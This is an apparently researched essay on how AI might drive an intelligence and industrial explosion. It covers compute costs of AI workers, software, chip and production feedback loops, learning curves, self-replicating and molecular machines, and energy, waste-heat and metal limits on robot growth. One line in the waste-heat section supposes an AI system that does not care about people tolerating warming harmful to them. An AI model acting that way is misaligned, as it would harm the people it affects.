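New chip designs could reduce the time processors spend waiting for memory. The start-up d-Matrix has put memory directly underneath the processor instead of beside it, and says this gives 20 times the bandwidth for the same area of chip. Each card holds only 32 gigabytes, so a large model would need many of them. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested the design.

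Smaller specialised models help too, because fewer active parameters mean less work per token. Suppose a firm uses a model a tenth of the size for 90% of its tokens and keeps the large model for the rest. The average cost per token falls to

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

of what it was, so the same chips support about five times as many workers. By Amdahl's law, the gain couldn't exceed tenfold even if the small model cost nothing to run.

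### Three feedback loops with different delays

If AI systems did this research themselves, they could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive it.

| Feedback loop | What AI would do | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About three months to train a new leading model |
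| Chip technology | Design better chips and manufacturing processes | Many months to adapt plants and produce a large stock |
| Chip production | Build and run more chip plants with robots | Years to build a plant |

A plant can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it would take the industry about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Software has no such delay, because a company can install a better model on all its chips at once. Some improvements, such as further training of an existing model, take much less than three months.

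Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over software research before chip design and manufacturing. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip designers work at other companies, often learn their skills through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas on physical hardware. Making chips also requires capable robots.

Software could therefore improve a great deal before any new factory opened. During the two years it takes to build a substrate plant, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would let the same chips run 100 times as many AI workers of a given ability. The section "Whether growth would speed up later, and what would finally stop it" covers whether such gains would accelerate. A system that relied on software gains alone would depend on whoever owned the existing chips, most of which are in the United States.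 Davidson and colleagues expect that more countries, including China and the Gulf states, would be involved if growth required new chip plants.

### Research needs chips too

A weakness of the software loop is that AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking, since a new training method may seem sound in theory but fail when tested. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and running its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training of models.

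If a company had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would get a hundredth as much compute for experiments. If waiting for experiments took up half of a project's time, even instant thinking would only double the pace. AI systems doing the research would also need some of the chips to run. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, so agents could soon compete with experiments for a large share of the company's compute.

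Better researchers could get more from each experiment by catching mistakes before a run starts, stopping failing runs early and testing most ideas on small models. Training is also becoming more efficient. The compute needed to train a model to a given level has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments at that level each year. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, and researchers can discover this only with a large run. A shortage of compute for experiments therefore seems more likely to slow the software loop than to stop it, though nobody knows by how much.

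### Whether a very large AI firm could afford its workers

A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's essay about automated firms objected that it ignored the cost of compute. By the reader's rough calculation, all the AI data centres in the United States could run at most a few tens of millions of AI workers. The bottom row of the table of AI workers gives a similar figure. It shows 40 million workers worldwide, of which about 28 million would be in the United States, since it has more than 70% of the world's AI compute. A company could run a million copies of its best engineer, but it couldn't do the same for every job, and other companies would want the same chips.

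Patel's suggested budget of $100 billion a year for Google's top decision-maker would use a large part of the supply. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which works out at roughly $15,000 a year for each one. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and at the higher price $100 billion would rent about 5 million H100 equivalents for a year. That is about as many as Google owned at the end of 2025, and an eighth of all those running now. One company could therefore buy this much computing power for its chief executive, but a few dozen companies could not all do so at once.

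The same reader argued that firms would often prefer one agent to many, because a team on a fixed budget has the handicap that Kim and colleagues measured. At best, a team would finish the same work sooner. Since a single agent is already fast and runs continuously, the reader expected firms to care more about cost than time.

Ord's estimate of how groups of agents scale gives a way to price the time saved by adding agents. Suppose one agent needs 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, to finish a project. If the speed-up is the number of agents to the power 0.6, 100 agents finish in 63 hours. This saves 39 days but uses 6,300 agent-hours instead of 1,000. If an agent uses one H100 equivalent, as in the bottom row of the table, it costs about $2 an hour at 2026 rental prices. The extra 5,300 agent-hours then cost about $10,600, or $270 for each day saved, which is cheap for almost any business project.

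Compute would not stay that cheap if AI could do most jobs, because owners would rent their chips to whoever could earn the most with them. If a chip could do work worth $100 an hour, as in Shulman's example, the extra agent-hours would be worth $530,000 elsewhere, or about $13,600 for each day saved. A system would pay that to open a factory sooner if the factory earned $1 million a day, but it would leave most routine projects to a single agent.

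## Whether growth would speed up later, and what would finally stop it

Binder's yearly doubling assumes that machines never become cheaper to make. Industries usually get better at making things as they grow, which would shorten the doubling time. If a factory's output can pay for a second factory in a year, and engineers then halve the cost of a factory, the same output pays for one in six months. *The Industrial Explosion* likewise says that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles.

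### What learning curves predict

Learning curves differ widely between industries. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times cumulative production has to double before a product's unit cost halves.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
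| The whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

These figures are not all comparable. Those for chips, agriculture and the whole economy count doublings of cumulative research spending rather than of production, and the one for robots comes from an investment firm that didn't publish its data. Solar power has a better record. According to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, prices fell by about 20% each time the world's installed capacity doubled, so they halved about every three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

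If the cost halves every *b* doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/*b*) times as long as the one before. With *b* = 3 and a first doubling of one year, the next two are shorter:

- first doubling: 12 months
- second doubling: 12 × 0.79 ≈ 9.5 months
- third doubling: 9.5 × 0.79 ≈ 7.6 months

The three doublings take 29 months instead of 36, so the acceleration makes little difference at first but far more over a long run. Thirty doublings would take 30 years at a constant pace but less than five years on this curve. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would take only 58 months, so something it leaves out must stop the process.

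Old industries would also be slow to start learning, because their cumulative production takes longer to double. If steel output had grown by 3% a year for a very long time, all the steel ever made would equal about 33 years of current output. Even if output then began to double every year, cumulative production would take about 4.6 years to double. Humanoid robots are so new that their cumulative production can double within months.

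Construction delays, which slow a faster-growing economy more, also weaken the link between cost and the speed of growth. The table applies Binder's formula for delays, from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, to an economy that could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year if new equipment started work at once.

| Cost of equipment | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
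| Today's | 10.5 months | 14 months |
| Half | 5.3 months | 8.6 months |
| A quarter | 2.6 months | 5.6 months |
| An eighth | 1.3 months | 3.9 months |

Builders would also learn to work faster, but Binder lists some steps that physically require a minimum amount of time, including hardening concrete and curing furnace linings.

Finally, not everything gets cheaper at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if one type of equipment has a poor learning curve and nothing can replace it, it could hold back all the rest. Suppose 90% of the economy's equipment, by cost, follows the curve above, while the other 10% never becomes cheaper. After nine doublings, the first part costs an eighth as much, and the total is

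0.9 / 8 + 0.1 ≈ 0.21

of what it was. Growth is then 4.7 times as fast as at the start, rather than eight times, and it could never exceed ten times. The slow learner need not be expensive at first. Chip plants or precision grinders could take up a small part of today's equipment and most of tomorrow's.

### Research as a faster route

Learning through production is too slow to explain Shulman's doubling times of a few months. With a six-month delay, equipment would have to become about eight times cheaper to bring the doubling time down to four months. If costs halve every three times the economy doubles, that takes nine doublings, by which point the economy is 512 times larger. Shulman expects AI researchers to find the improvements much earlier. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* similarly argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings than human engineers to halve a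 cost.

That depends partly on whether gains in AI software would themselves accelerate. The condition for acceleration is stricter for software than for robots. Robots that can build robots multiply even if the technology never improves, so any fall in the cost of building them makes them multiply faster. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI systems doing research rises only when the software becomes more efficient. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, which means *b* in the table has to be below one. In the past, *b* was 0.2 for chip technology, well below that threshold, and three for the economy as a whole, well above it. The table gives no figure for AI software, and extra researchers would also have to share the chips available for experiments.

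If software progress did accelerate, better designs for machines could arrive while the physical economy was still near its present size, but engineers would have to build and test them. Shulman's doubling time of months therefore looks possible after a period of rapid invention, but not for the first doubling.

### What animals show about the maximum speed

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast machines could ever reproduce. At 29°C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days, doubling every 29 hours. Rats are stronger and have more complicated brains, and in good conditions their population can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that self-reproducing machines might eventually double in days or weeks, which they treat as an upper bound on the speed.

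Some readers objected that biology shows only what evolution happened to find. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that living things set a lower bound on what is possible, because they are nowhere near the theoretical limits of strength or energy efficiency. This is a fair objection to calling the fly a speed limit, though the fly also isn't good evidence that an economy could match its speed.

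A fruit fly, like Shulman's farm chickens, lives on ready-made food. It also produces only more flies, whereas an economy has to build its own mines, power lines and chip plants.

The energy needed shows how much the ready-made food matters. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the growth of single-celled organisms at about a ten-thousandth of a gram per joule, or 10 megajoules per kilogram, and the fastest doubling of a bacterium at about 500 seconds. Ten megajoules is not unusually cheap, since many industrial materials have a theoretical minimum of about the same size. But a kilogram of bacteria that doubled in 500 seconds would use

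10,000,000 / 500 = 20,000 watts

In a sunny place, about 400 square metres of solar panels produce that much power on average. Bacteria can grow that fast only where something else has already collected the energy.

Flies also can't follow a building plan. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that there is no way to write software for a fly's brain. Researchers can steer flies, but that is far short of getting them to assemble a motor. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper on "fly microbots", the Rowland Institute's Rayshubskiy lab reported using genetic changes, visual cues and smells to make fruit flies walk along set routes and haul objects nearly as heavy as themselves.

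Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate the learning curves in their second argument for very fast doubling. When they wrote, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and they estimate that the Earth could support 10^14, a billion times as many. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every five doublings, the last doubling would take about six days. It would take nine hours if the time halves after every three doublings, and 0.03 seconds if it halves after every one. Nobody could assemble a robot in 0.03 seconds, so at least the steepest curve must flatten long before the number of robots reaches 10^14.

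The extrapolation also works only for robots, which start from almost nothing. Smelters and power stations already operate on a world scale. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, and Davidson and Hadshar's limit for the robots is 10,000 terawatts. Energy use could therefore double only about nine times, compared with 30 doublings for robots. If costs halve with every three doublings, energy equipment would end up costing an eighth as much as it does at the start, and robots about a thousandth.

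### A power system that rebuilds itself in weeks

An engineering design is a better guide than an animal to how fast growth could become. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another one. Most of the material in today's panels is there so that they last for decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, lasting a year is good enough, so he designs thin plastic-film panels, light power lines and iron-air batteries to last that long.

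With storage and 1,000 km of transmission, this system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. It would double in 16 days, counting the factories that make its parts and the time needed to build them. Other designs would double in between ten days and a month, even with 12 days of transport between each pair of steps. If the parts came from factories like today's, doubling would take about 32 days.

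These limits come from energy alone. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed on a large scale. Binder also used an AI model to estimate how long each plant would take to build, and most of the estimates were two to three weeks. Nobody has built an aluminium smelter nearly that fast. But the result supports Shulman's guess that energy supply could one day double every month.

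Energy alone wouldn't make the whole economy double that fast. When Binder makes energy free in his model of present technology, the doubling time falls only from 7.2 months to 5.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips may be harder to speed up because their supply chains are much longer, but he has no comparable estimate for them.

### Molecular machines and self-reproducing factories

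Much smaller machines might avoid the long supply chains. If everything is built at one-fifth scale but tools move at the same speed, each tool finishes a movement in a fifth of the time and makes its own weight in products five times as fast. An engineer commenting on Binder's series estimated that a miniature economy at this scale could double in about five weeks, and could then build full-sized goods. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule. Cutting accurate gears would also be harder, since every tolerance would shrink.

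The engineer Eric Drexler took the idea to its limit in *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes machines that build products by placing molecules exactly where the design requires them. Cells contain something similar in ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble proteins that can go on to build harder materials such as bone. Cells show that molecular machines can follow instructions and copy themselves, but not that they can make steel or silicon chips, and no one has built a general-purpose molecular factory. Open Philanthropy (2015) interviewed Drexler about whether such manufacturing was feasible, as part of an investigation into the field.

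Simpler self-reproducing machines do exist, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) surveys both real and imagined ones. A LEGO robot has assembled a copy of itself, but only from prepared parts. The molecular assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed remains theoretical. By their comparison, it would reproduce about 1,000 times more slowly than living things but at least ten times faster than ordinary industrial machinery.

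In 1980 a NASA study designed a larger system, a factory on the Moon that would grow from a seed of about 100 tonnes using lunar soil. The plan allowed hard-to-make parts, such as electronics, to come from Earth. Nobody has built this factory either. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* describes continuing work on a lunar machine that would use only local materials, but the researchers have so far developed only some aspects of it.

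Even perfect molecular machines would need energy and give off heat. Freitas calculated in 2000 how fast microscopic replicators could turn the world's living matter into copies of themselves, if this took about 100 megajoules per kilogram. They would need around 20 months to do it without warming the planet by more than about 4°C, and faster replicators would warm it more. Binder finds that molecular machines that stored energy overnight and sent it over long distances would still take weeks to double. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days for machines that did everything where the sunlight fell.

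Small machines also lose part of their advantage when packed together. A cell on its own takes in food and loses heat through its whole surface, but a cell in the middle of a large pile can do so only through its neighbours.

### Engineered organisms

One commenter on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested using living creatures as workers. Small insect-like creatures would multiply every one to three days, then merge and transform into large working animals, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. AI systems would control them remotely to build ordinary mines and factories. The advantage is that living things don't depend on gears, magnets or chips shipped from the other side of the world.

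Davidson replied that metamorphosis changes one organism, and that he knew of no case of millions of small organisms combining into a large one. He also raised Wiblin's point that larger animals reproduce more slowly, and asked how such creatures would adapt to whatever work the economy needed. Other readers added that merging so much tissue might produce too much waste heat, and that designing it would take a superhuman understanding of biology. The commenter thought fast simulations of chemistry and biology might be enough. But Davidson accepted some chance that advanced biotechnology would let an economy skip the robot stage.

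The creatures would also need feeding. Crops typically store only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, while a good solar panel captures about 20%. Engineered organisms fed on existing grain might help a system through its first few doublings, but they would need far more land than machines would to support a large economy.

### How many robots the Earth could power

About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that 5% of this runs robots that use 100 watts each, as a human body does:

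2 × 10^17 × 0.05 / 100 = 10^14 robots

That is more than 12,000 robots per person. In his interview with Wiblin, Shulman reaches a similar figure of 10,000 per person by assuming that people capture 5% to 10% of the sunlight.

Land is the first difficulty. Binder calculates that his panels would deliver about 6 × 10^15 watts if they covered all the land on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar's robots would need 10^16 watts, so some panels would have to float on the sea.

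The estimate also leaves out the energy that factories use. People run on about 100 watts of food, but the world uses 20 terawatts, or roughly 2,400 watts per person, for everything else, including manufacturing and transport. Robots don't need heated homes, but an economy that keeps building would need a lot of energy to smelt metal. If each robot accounts for 2,500 watts in total, the estimated number of robots is much lower.

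| Energy supply | Watts per robot | Number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all sunlight | 100 | 100 trillion |
| Panels on all land | 100 | 60 trillion |
| Panels on all land | 2,500 | 2.4 trillion |
| Panels on a tenth of the land | 2,500 | 240 billion |

The bottom row still amounts to about 30 robots per person and 30 times today's energy use, which is only about five doublings. Covering all the land would allow about eight doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would therefore reach the limits of the land in five to eight years, leaving little time for learning curves to cut the doubling time to days.

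### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that fusion and fossil fuels add new heat to the planet, whereas sunlight would have arrived anyway. The effect is small at present. The world's energy use of about twenty terawatts, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4.

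If energy use from fuels or reactors doubled every year, waste heat would reach that 4 watts per square metre in less than seven years. The 10^16 watts in the robot estimate would add 20. A simple radiation calculation gives about 5°C of warming from that, and effects such as extra water vapour would add considerably more. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) applies the same argument to computing and warns that the Earth's heat balance has little margin.

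Solar power reduces the heat problem but doesn't remove it, because panels are dark. If desert sand absorbs 65% of the sunlight and a panel absorbs 90%, the panel adds 50 watts of heat per square metre where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre. That is about as much as the electricity it generates. Panels on dark ground or water would add much less.

A system that didn't care about people or farming could tolerate more warming than we could. But its machines would still have to get rid of heat, which is harder in hotter surroundings.

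### Metals and falling ore quality

Binder compares the amounts of each element his solar power system would need with known deposits. Caesium and iodine would run short at around 100 terawatts, about five times today's energy use, although seawater contains iodine and other panel designs could avoid caesium. Tin would run short before 1,000 terawatts.

He writes that copper would become a problem only once panels covered most of the land, but his own figures suggest it would happen earlier. Covering all the land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. Reserves, meaning deposits worth mining at present prices, contain about 1 billion tonnes, enough for less than a fifth of the land. Known resources of every quality contain 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for a little over a quarter. Engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant but needs thicker wires.

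Metals become more expensive to mine before they run out, because the remaining ore is lower quality. Miners already dig up about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and ore half as rich would require 400. The increase would be greater for rare metals. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as we produce today would cost more than the whole economy produces.

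Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. They add that the human body shows how much a machine can do with carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This history is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because substitutes took decades to develop. But a system that replaced its panels every year could recycle the metals from the old ones.

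A growing economy that had used up the Earth's land and safe margin for waste heat would have to look for energy in space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room for waste heat as the Earth, enough for the economy to double another 31 times. The first machines to collect that energy would have to be launched from the Earth by rocket or built by something like NASA's lunar seed factory.
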